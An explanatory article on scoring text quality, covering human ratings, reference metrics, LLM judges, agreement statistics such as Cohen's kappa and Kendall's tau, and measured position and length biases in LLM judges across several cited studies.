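# Scoring the quality of text: the errors of LLM judges and the alternatives to them

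## What a score for text quality is and how scores are checked

Scoring the quality of a text means giving it a number or a rank based on how good the writing is. Teachers do this with essays, and editors do it with submissions. Developers of large language models (LLMs, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) do it with their models' output, often thousands of texts at a time, to find out which of two models writes better or whether a change has made a model worse. Most writing tasks have no answer key. For example, a hundred summaries of the same news article can all be different and all be good.

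For decades, researchers either asked people to rate a text or used a formula to compare it with one written by a person. Many now prompt an LLM, called an LLM judge, to score a text or choose the better of two. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on natural language generation (NLG, the production of text by machine). Fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, while the share using formulas stayed at about 95%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the LLM judge against people.

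### Four ways to score a summary

Take an article about a bridge that will close in March for eight months of repairs, and two summaries of it:

- Summary A: Drivers will lose the bridge in March and get it back in November.
- Summary B: The bridge will shut for eight weeks from March.

A is right. B reads well and gets the length of the closure wrong.

People can rate each summary by itself, say from 1 to 5, which is called pointwise scoring. They can also read two summaries and choose the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. Choosing spares them from deciding what a 4 means, but it takes far more judgments. If 16 systems each summarize 100 articles, pointwise scoring takes 1,600 judgments, while comparing every pair of systems on every article takes 12,000. An LLM judge needs 24,000 because its choice can depend on which text comes first, so it has to see each pair in both orders,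 as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. Some projects save work by comparing every system with only one fixed rival.

A formula needs a text to compare the summaries with. Suppose an editor has written the reference "The bridge will shut for eight months from March." A crude metric could count how many of its nine words appear in each summary. B contains eight and A contains four, so the wrong summary scores twice as high. Real metrics of this kind, such as BLEU and ROUGE, also count runs of several words, but they have the same weakness. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that a paraphrase with identical meaning may score low. Newer metrics turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. That should help A, though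 two sentences that differ only by a "not" can still get similar lists.

An LLM judge needs no reference text and can work pointwise or pairwise. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested ten LLMs as judges with four forms of prompt. One asked for a number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". A third asked whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. The last asked the LLM to choose between the response and one from a fixed rival. The form of the prompt affected the resulting rankings nearly as much as the choice of LLM did, so saying only that an LLM scored a text leaves out much of how the score was produced.

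### What the number covers

Summary A is more accurate than B, but someone could reasonably prefer B's style. Raters also look at coherence (whether the sentences hang together) and fluency (whether they read as natural, correct language). Another aspect of quality is the text's effect on a reader, such as whether someone who saw only the summary would go to a closed bridge. Measuring that requires observing what readers do, and many evaluations leave it out on purpose. In *MAUVE* (2021), a paper on the gap between machine and human text, raters assessed each text without regard to how it would help a user at a task. Researchers also use many different names for aspects of quality. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that Howcroft and colleagues found 204 named dimensions of quality in 165 papers and could reduce them only to 71 distinct criteria.

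Any single score combines some of these qualities. Suppose a rater gives summary A 5 for accuracy and 3 for style, and gives summary B 1 for accuracy and 5 for style. If both qualities count equally, A wins with an average of 4 to B's 3. If style counts three times as much as accuracy, B wins with a weighted average of 4 to A's 3.5. A person or an LLM judge who gives one overall score also applies weights like these, but doesn't state them.

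In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) broke down a total score by criterion. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored six school students' essays and 24 LLM essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44. Two formal criteria, spelling and a register that suits the genre, accounted for 44.7% of that lead, and nearly every LLM essay got full marks on both. The students came first or tied for first on the two creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing. The LLM essays stayed ahead under the other weightings that Park and Han tried, so the lead doesn't depend on one formula, but the totals alone don't show how well the students did on creativity. The raters also agreed much more on the total (0.82 on an index where 1 is full agreement) than on natural phrasing (0.23). The sample is very small,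 and the raters were guessing who wrote each essay while they scored it.

### Raw agreement, rank correlation and kappa

Researchers usually test a scoring method by comparing its output with human judgments of the same texts. When the judgments are choices, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. The often-quoted 80% agreement between LLM judges and people is raw agreement.

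For scores on a scale, exact matches are rarer and matter less. Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the texts in the same order. One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of texts that both raters order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a small adjustment). Five texts make ten pairs, so if the raters agree on nine and disagree on one, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1 and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank and has the same range. Neither measure is affected by the level of the scores, so a judge that gives every text two points more than people do still gets a 1.

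Raw agreement has a different defect. Two raters who never read the texts would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose a person and an LLM judge compare 200 pairs of texts, labeled A and B, and agree on 170 of them, or 85%.

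If both choose A half the time, then p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

If each chooses A 80% of the time, then p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ = (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

The drop occurs because most of the 85% agreement in the lopsided case comes from pairs where A was the likely answer anyway. The person picks B only 40 times in that case, and the judge agrees on 25 of those pairs. In the even case, the person picks B 100 times and the judge agrees on 85.

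Kappa falls below raw agreement even when no answer dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one dominant rating category. But solving the kappa formula for chance agreement (p_e) with these figures gives about 0.51, which is roughly what two evenly used categories produce.

Kappa is hard to use when all or nearly all pairs have the same answer. If a person picks A in all of 50 pairs and the judge picks A in 49, they agree on 98%, chance agreement is also 98%, and kappa is 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case of high agreement where kappa is negative. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for test sets that lean heavily to one side and relies on raw agreement and two alternative indices. That is defensible,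 but the zero is not simply a mistake, because 50 pairs with the same answer give almost no evidence that the judge would notice when B is better.

Agreement and kappa can also differ because they are calculated on different items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and equates 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.48. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were used evenly, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be about 0.78. The reported kappa is probably lower because it includes the pairs that people called ties, while the agreement figure leaves them out, so part of the gap between agreement and kappa comes from this difference in items and not from the correction for chance.

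Plain kappa also treats every disagreement between ordered ratings as equally bad, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports both wherever the verdicts have an order.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement repeats across runs or raters, and validity is how well it captures the quality it is meant to capture. For example, a judge that always picks whichever text comes first will choose summary A over summary B every time A is shown first, and B every time the order is reversed. Its reliability is perfect, but it has no validity because its choice depends only on the order of the texts.

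This judge always picks the first text, and comparing it with people reveals this only if the position of the better text varies across the test set. If the better text comes first in half of the pairs, the judge agrees with people 50% of the time and its kappa is 0. If the better text always comes first, its raw agreement is 100%. Norman and colleagues found this problem with RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 pairs, each with an answer that people preferred and one they rejected. One standard way of loading it puts the preferred answer first every time. Kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones in that case, because even a good judge gets 0 when the human answer never varies. Once they shuffled the positions, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

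No judge in the study was as bad as the imaginary one, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a milder form of the same problem. On MT-Bench its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent from run to run (0.992, where 1 is perfect), the best result of any judge tested for repeatability. Yet swapping the two texts changed its verdict on 19% of the items. A developer who checked only repeatability would have wrongly chosen this judge.

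Reliable human panels can also disagree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes two such panels whose scores barely correlate.

### Scoring one text and ranking systems

An editor who wants to know whether this summary is fit to print needs a good score for one text. A developer choosing between two models needs only their averages to come out in the right order, which can be a much easier demand. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives both calculations, for m systems that each write a text for the same n tasks:

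Text level: r = (1/n) Σ C(X_i, Y_i)

System level: r = C(X̄, Ȳ)

X_i holds the method's scores for the m texts written for task i, Y_i holds the human scores for the same texts, and C is a correlation. The text-level correlation is the average of C(X_i, Y_i) over the n tasks. The system-level correlation is C(X̄, Ȳ), where X̄ and Ȳ hold each system's method scores and human scores, averaged over all tasks.

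Averaging cancels random errors but not errors that consistently favor one system. Suppose system X writes the better summary for 70 of 100 articles. A judge that errs at random on 30% of the pairs will give X about 58 wins (49 of the 70 it deserved, plus 9 of the other 30), so X still wins overall. A judge that errs on only 25 pairs, but always in favor of system Y, will give X 45 wins and pick the wrong system. Gera and colleagues point out that, for judges in general, how errors are distributed across systems matters as well as how many there are. In their comparison, judges that did better on single pairs did not always rank systems better.

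The difference between how well metrics match human scores for whole systems and for single sentences is older than LLM judges. For translation into English, BLEU correlated with human scores at above 0.9 per system but below 0.5 per sentence, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019).

Recent LLM judges also show it, to varying degrees. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They then ranked nine systems based on the judges' verdicts.

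| Judge | Kappa with voters, per verdict | Tau with voters' ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Nine systems make 36 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that the judge put 34 of them in the same order as the voters. GPT-6 Luna matched the voters on 21 pairs, close to the 18 expected by chance. Before the study, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the judges' rankings would be close to the voters' despite poor agreement on single verdicts, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67.

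The kappas probably understate how good the judges are. Each human verdict is one user's vote, which may be careless or eccentric. Han and Kim also dropped the human votes that were ties but kept the judges' ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders and recorded a tie if it answered "tie" in either order or changed its choice when the order changed. This happened on 12% to 22% of the pairs, depending on the judge. The good rankings may also mislead, because a high tau across a wide field is weak evidence of how well a judge ranks close rivals. Gao and colleagues built LLM rankings that correlated above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's overall, but the agreement fell sharply among systems of similar quality. Developers comparing two versions of the same model are usually comparing systems that close.

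## MT-Bench and how far model graders agree with people

An LLM judge is an ordinary chat model with a prompt in front of it and a short program behind it. The paper that gave the method its name, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), includes the full prompt. A comparison of two answers goes like this:

1. A program pastes a user's question and the two answers into a template, under the labels Assistant A and Assistant B.
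2. The template asks for an impartial judgment and lists the criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also warns against favoring an answer for its position, its length or the assistant's name.
3. The model writes a short explanation.
4. It ends its reply with a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie.
5. The program searches the reply for that letter and records it.

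For pointwise scoring, the template holds one answer and asks for a rating from 1 to 10.

The last step fails when the model ignores the format. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did so in 22.5% to 78.8% of its replies, depending on the prompt. It often wrote an ordinary sentence such as "Answer A is better than answer B", which the program couldn't read. GPT-4 never broke the format in the same test.

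The judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict so that the reasoning can inform its choice, but the answers it is shown can cause errors in that reasoning. One question asked for the total price of some books. GPT-4 got the right total, $280, when it solved the problem alone. As a judge choosing between answers of $115 and $295, it worked out the three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. On ten math questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6. Having it write a solution separately and adding that solution to the judge's prompt reduced it to 3.

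### What 3,000 comparisons cost

A judge of this kind needs no reference text, and a developer who wants to grade humor instead of accuracy only has to change a sentence in the prompt. It is also cheap. Suppose a developer wants 3,000 comparisons, each in both orders, which makes 6,000 calls to the model. If each prompt runs to 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and each reply to 200, the job takes 7.2 million tokens of input and 1.2 million of output. The list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and those of OpenAI in late 2026 give these totals:

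| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $132 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $106 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.32 |

Anthropic halves its prices for jobs that can wait. If Fable 5.2 wrote another 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the cost of the job would rise to about $586.

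Zheng and colleagues paid people $20 to judge 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. People voted after each of the two rounds in a question, so a vote cost 50 cents and took a little under a minute. At that rate, 3,000 votes cost $1,500 and take 43 hours of work, which is 14 times the price of using Fable 5.2 and over 1,000 times the price of using Haiku 5.5. This estimate assumes 2023 wages and only one person's vote on each pair.

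### Where the 80% figure comes from

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench in 2023 because multiple-choice tests of knowledge barely distinguished chat-trained models from the base models they were built from, even though users strongly preferred the chat-trained ones. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, ten in each of eight categories, and every question has a follow-up. One of the writing questions asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Only ten of the 80 questions are in the writing category, while 30 are about math, coding or reasoning.

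Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs too. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its choice changed. They defined agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen person and GPT-4 gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They measured agreement between people the same way, using two different people.

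| First round of MT-Bench | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |

The second round gave nearly the same results, and so did 3,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4 agreed with those users 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. The widely quoted claim that LLM judges agree with people over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other, is based on the figures that exclude ties.

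That column covers 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, or 64%. In the other 36%, at least one of them called a tie. The two agreement rates imply that both called a tie in only about a third of those cases. So the 85% measures how often GPT-4 and a person pick the same winner when neither calls a tie. It doesn't measure whether GPT-4 can tell when two answers are equally good.

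Many of the pairs were also easy to judge. LLaMA-13B had no chat training, and people could usually see that its answers were worse than GPT-4's. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose with the gap between two models' win rates, from 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for those with the widest gaps. A developer comparing two good models today should expect agreement nearer 70%, even without ties.

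GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't mean it judges better than they do. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge that tends to side with the majority gets this advantage. A single person agreed with the majority 90% of the time, though that majority presumably included the person's own vote.

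The human votes were not very firm either. When someone disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed them the model's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

### An audit of 21 newer judges

GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge. Norman and colleagues repeated the test in March and April 2026 with 21 judges from nine providers, and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in February or March 2026. The researchers turned off or minimized extended reasoning in the models that had it, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on. Besides MT-Bench and RewardBench, they used 350 items from *JudgeBench* (2024), which pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one.

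| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The audit's main claim is that raw agreement greatly overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge.

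The drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48 is too large to come from correcting for chance alone, because the kappa appears to include the ties that the agreement figure leaves out. If A, B and tie are about equally common, as the audit assumes, chance agreement is one third. Running the kappa formula backwards then gives the raw agreement that belongs with a kappa of 0.48:

p_o = 0.48 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 ≈ 0.65

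Including ties therefore lowers agreement from 85% to about 65%. Correcting for chance lowers it by another 17 points, slightly less than half of the total drop. The 65% is very close to the 66% that GPT-4 got in 2023 with ties included, which supports this reading.

Norman and colleagues instead argue that the gap between raw agreement and kappa is wider on MT-Bench than on the other two benchmarks because its balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance. But balanced labels lower chance agreement, and having three labels instead of two lowers it further. On a balanced test with two labels, kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so the gap is 1 − p_o, the share of items the judge got wrong. This fits the results on RewardBench, where the judges were wrong on about 9% of items and the average gap was 10 points.

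A kappa of 0.48 also looks less bad when compared with agreement between people. Over both rounds of MT-Bench, two people agreed about 65% of the time with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.47 if chance agreement is again one third. The 21 judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, so the best of them agree with a person about as well as another person does. The 2023 claim still holds after correcting for chance, though the level of agreement is much lower than "over 80%" suggests.

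People's votes on MT-Bench disagree so much that judges have little room to improve. Kappa on MT-Bench was 0.45 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4.1 and 0.46 for GPT-5.4. On JudgeBench, where there is a right answer, it was 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. Newer models are much better at spotting errors, but this doesn't show on MT-Bench.

The audit found large changes in rank from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places. But ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because neighboring judges differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, and the margin of error on a single kappa with 2,391 comparisons is roughly 0.03 either way. The drop in Llama's kappa from 0.47 to 0.28 is better evidence than its fall in rank. A developer who had chosen it for its MT-Bench result would have had a judge that often picks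 the wrong answer when correctness matters.

The judges' verdicts had almost no correlation with the difference in length between the two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). This is encouraging, but it comes from one prompt on one benchmark, and the calculation doesn't control for the quality of the answers. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that judges no longer favor long answers.

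In Han and Kim's comparison with Chatbot Arena voters, the later models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had kappas well below any in the audit on MT-Bench. However, Han and Kim's treatment of ties lowered those kappas, so the difference doesn't show that judges have become worse.

### Agreement depends on the task

MT-Bench covers one kind of task, answering a chatbot user's questions. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 sets of human ratings, from grammar and translation to recipes and medical safety. This collection is called JUDGE-BENCH and is different from JudgeBench. Where possible, the models got the same instructions as the human raters. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, which had the best average results, with a kappa of 0.28 on ratings by category and a Spearman's rho of 0.50 on ratings along a scale.

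The results behind those averages vary greatly. The last column of this table shows how well a single human rater agreed with the panel's combined ratings, where the data allowed an estimate.

| What GPT-4o rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar-natural) | kappa | 0.84 | no estimate |
| Recipes | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
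| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | rho | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in a conversation (Topical Chat) | rho | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of a conversation (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On recipes, GPT-4o agreed with the panel better than a typical panel member did. On conversational replies, it did far worse than a single person, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain its low agreement. The negative kappa for safety means that it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Some models refused to rate sensitive material, and the researchers filled the gaps with random ratings, which pulls kappa toward zero but can't make it negative.

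GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best at judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a text is wordy, while two open models from Mistral did best at judging coherence and consistency. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a text is. A developer who has checked a judge on one quality therefore knows little about how it will do on another.

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that, across all 11 models, ratings agreed more with those of non-experts than with those of experts, and more with human ratings of human-written text than with human ratings of machine-written text. The second finding is a concern because developers mostly use judges on machine-written text. However, both comparisons are between datasets with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

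### Asking the same judge again

An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same text, because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so in theory it gives the same reply every time.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. Most pairs were much steadier (the medians were 4% and 6%), but for 28% of them more than a fifth of the runs differed from the majority. At temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

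These figures come from a deliberately hard test, in which both answers in each pair were good and the judges scored them almost equally. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers from run to run, so order may explain some of the reversals. Both judges are small models from OpenAI. Still, developers often have to compare answers this close. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

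Pointwise scores were also noisy. A single score on the 10-point scale had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points on average.

Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict helps. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. But using 11 runs for each of the 3,000 comparisons priced above would raise the cost with Fable 5.2 from $106 to about $1,160, not far below the $1,500 for human votes. With Haiku 5.5, the cost would still be under $15.

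Repeated runs show only what a judge usually answers, and that answer may be wrong. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, eight judges scored above 0.95 for repeatability on MT-Bench at temperature 0. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had a position bias above 0.10, meaning that one position won over 60% of the time when it should have won half. Claude Opus 4.6 had high repeatability and almost no position bias.

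*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a more extreme case with two small models that run on an ordinary computer. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers, which came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their rank correlations with the average human score were only 0.26 and 0.30, even though the nine people agreed with each other almost perfectly. LLaMA also scored the answers 23 points higher than people did on average. Averaging more runs would not have corrected that error, because LLaMA nearly always repeated its scores exactly.

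## News summaries judged in both orders: position and length bias

A judge with position bias favors a text because of where it appears in the prompt, and one with length bias favors the longer text more than its quality warrants. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured both biases on the same news summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They used 200 Guardian science articles published between July and October 2025, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Four open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) each summarized every article. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then compared the summaries in pairs.

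Each of the 200 articles had four summaries, which make six pairs per article and 1,200 pairs in total. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts. The researchers ran the whole set twice, once with the article above the two summaries and once with it below. The prompt asked which summary the judge preferred and required an answer of A or B. No people rated the summaries. The test can expose errors without a known right answer, because if a judge's choice changes when the summaries trade places, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, whichever summary is better.

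### Why longer summaries won

Each summary could be at most a tenth of the article's length, or 100 words for a 1,000-word article. When the judges compared the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the time. Zarei and colleagues then used a program to count the words in each draft. If a draft was more than 10% over or under the target, the program sent the summarizer the difference in words and a request for another version, until the draft fit. Once the lengths were nearly equal, the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

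Evening out the lengths of the summaries also evens out their content, so the drop of 17 points isn't a measure of length bias. GLM-4.5-Air's typical first draft was 23% of the target length, while GPT-OSS-120b's was 93%. For a 1,000-word article, where the target was 100 words, that is 23 words against 93. GLM's drafts appeared in half of all pairs. A careful reader would often prefer the longer summary in such a pair because it covers more of the article.

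Pairs in which the extra words add nothing can separate a preference for length from a preference for useful content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that three of five judges favored longer answers whether or not the additions were useful. The other two, GPT-4o and a Claude model, marked answers down for filler but still rewarded completeness. Length bias therefore varies by judge, and a developer has to test for it.

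The 74% seems to conflict with the audit by Norman and colleagues, which found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011). Part of the contrast comes from comparing a percentage with a correlation. Among Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was only about 0.25. That is still far above 0.011, and the choice of judges can't explain the difference, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b.

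The difference between the texts is a more likely cause. A longer summary can include more facts, but a longer answer to a math question on MT-Bench isn't necessarily more likely to be right. Also, if the judge preferred long answers on some questions and short ones on others, a correlation over the whole benchmark would hide the preference for long answers.

### One pair in two orders

Take the article about the bridge again, with two accurate summaries:

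- Summary X: The bridge will close in March for eight months of repairs.
- Summary Y: Repairs will shut the bridge from March to November.

In the first call, the prompt shows the article, then summary X labeled A, then summary Y labeled B. The second call swaps the summaries, so that Y comes first as A and X comes second as B, and changes nothing else. Suppose the judge answers A both times. When the program translates the letters back into summaries, X has won the first call and Y has won the second. The judge chose the first slot twice, so its verdicts give no reason to prefer either summary.

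These are all the possible outcomes, including those that occur only when the prompt allows ties:

| X shown first | Y shown first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins consistently |
| B | A | Y wins consistently |
| A | A | First slot twice |
| B | B | Second slot twice |
| Tie | A or B (or the reverse) | Tie in one order |
| Tie | Tie | Tie in both orders |

With ties ruled out, the judges chose the same slot twice in 24% to 53% of the length-controlled pairs. The favored slot depended on where the article was:

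| Judge | Article above: first slot twice | Article above: second slot twice | Article below: first slot twice | Article below: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

The slot next to the article (the first when the article is above the summaries, the second when it is below) had the higher figure in seven of the eight cases, though by only one point for GPT-OSS-120b with the article below. DeepSeek-V3.1 overwhelmingly favored the first slot when the article was above but favored the second when it was below, so its bias isn't simply toward the first text.

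Some of these reversals come from random variation rather than order. Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts several times, with the article below the summaries, and GPT-OSS-120b changed about 15% of its choices from one run to the next. It would therefore reverse roughly 15% of pairs even if order had no effect, which accounts for most of its 24% reversal rate in this layout. The nearly even split between the two slots also points to random variation. GPT-4o-mini changed only about 2% of its choices between runs, so nearly all of its 46% reversal rate comes from position.

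### Close pairs and clear ones

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, ran 15 judges through more than 150,000 evaluations. Position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the texts, and only weakly on the length of the material in the prompt. A formula used by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, helps to explain why quality matters so much. Leaving out ties, it is:

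Log-odds of choosing X when X comes first: 2(θ + β)

Log-odds of choosing X when X comes second: 2(θ − β)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing X divided by the chance of choosing Y. θ is how much better the judge finds X, and β is how strongly it favors the first slot (negative if it favors the second). Suppose β is 0.5. If the judge finds the texts equally good (θ = 0), it chooses X 73% of the time when X comes first and 27% when X comes second, and it picks the same slot in both orders for 61% of pairs. If it finds X much better (θ = 2), it chooses X 99% of the time when X comes first and 95% when X comes second, and it picks the same slot in both orders for only 5% of pairs. The same position bias rarely changes the result when one text is clearly better.

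Results for the same judges on different texts fit this account. In Norman and colleagues' audit, GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdict on 5% of MT-Bench pairs, which often differ widely in quality, compared with about 24% of the news summaries. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and at least 28% of the summaries. The prompts also differed, so differences in quality may not fully explain these results.

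The rate depends on the difference that the judge can detect. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose to 38% on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are hard to spot. Claude Opus 4.6 usually spots them, and its rate fell from 4% on MT-Bench to 2% on JudgeBench.

One of Zarei and colleagues' own checks gives this explanation less support. If judges fall back on position when two summaries are hard to tell apart, the reversals should occur mostly in the pairs with the most similar summaries. But the reversed pairs were only slightly more similar than the rest (0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where 1 means the same content). The researchers respond that nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of each other. Similar content is also a poor guide to similar quality, since a summary that wrongly says "eight weeks" is almost identical to one that correctly says "eight months".

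### Claude Haiku 4.5 in two tests

Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. The pairs came from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The model's verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second both times on 794 pairs and the summary shown first both times on one. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the same model changed its verdict on only 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 16% of JudgeBench pairs.

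The texts can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini judged the same SummEval pairs with the same prompt and changed its verdict on 329, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142. The prompt probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues told the judges to output only a single letter, whereas the audit collected written reasoning with each verdict. Haiku may depend on that reasoning more than the other two models. Testing this would require running both prompts on the same pairs.

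The layout doesn't explain the result either. Zhang and colleagues put the article above the summaries, so judges that always favored the summary next to the article would have favored the first. All three judges favored the second, which came last in the prompt. In Zarei and colleagues' prompt, more instructions followed the summaries. The preference for the summary next to the article may therefore be specific to that prompt, and a developer who changes the template should measure position bias again.

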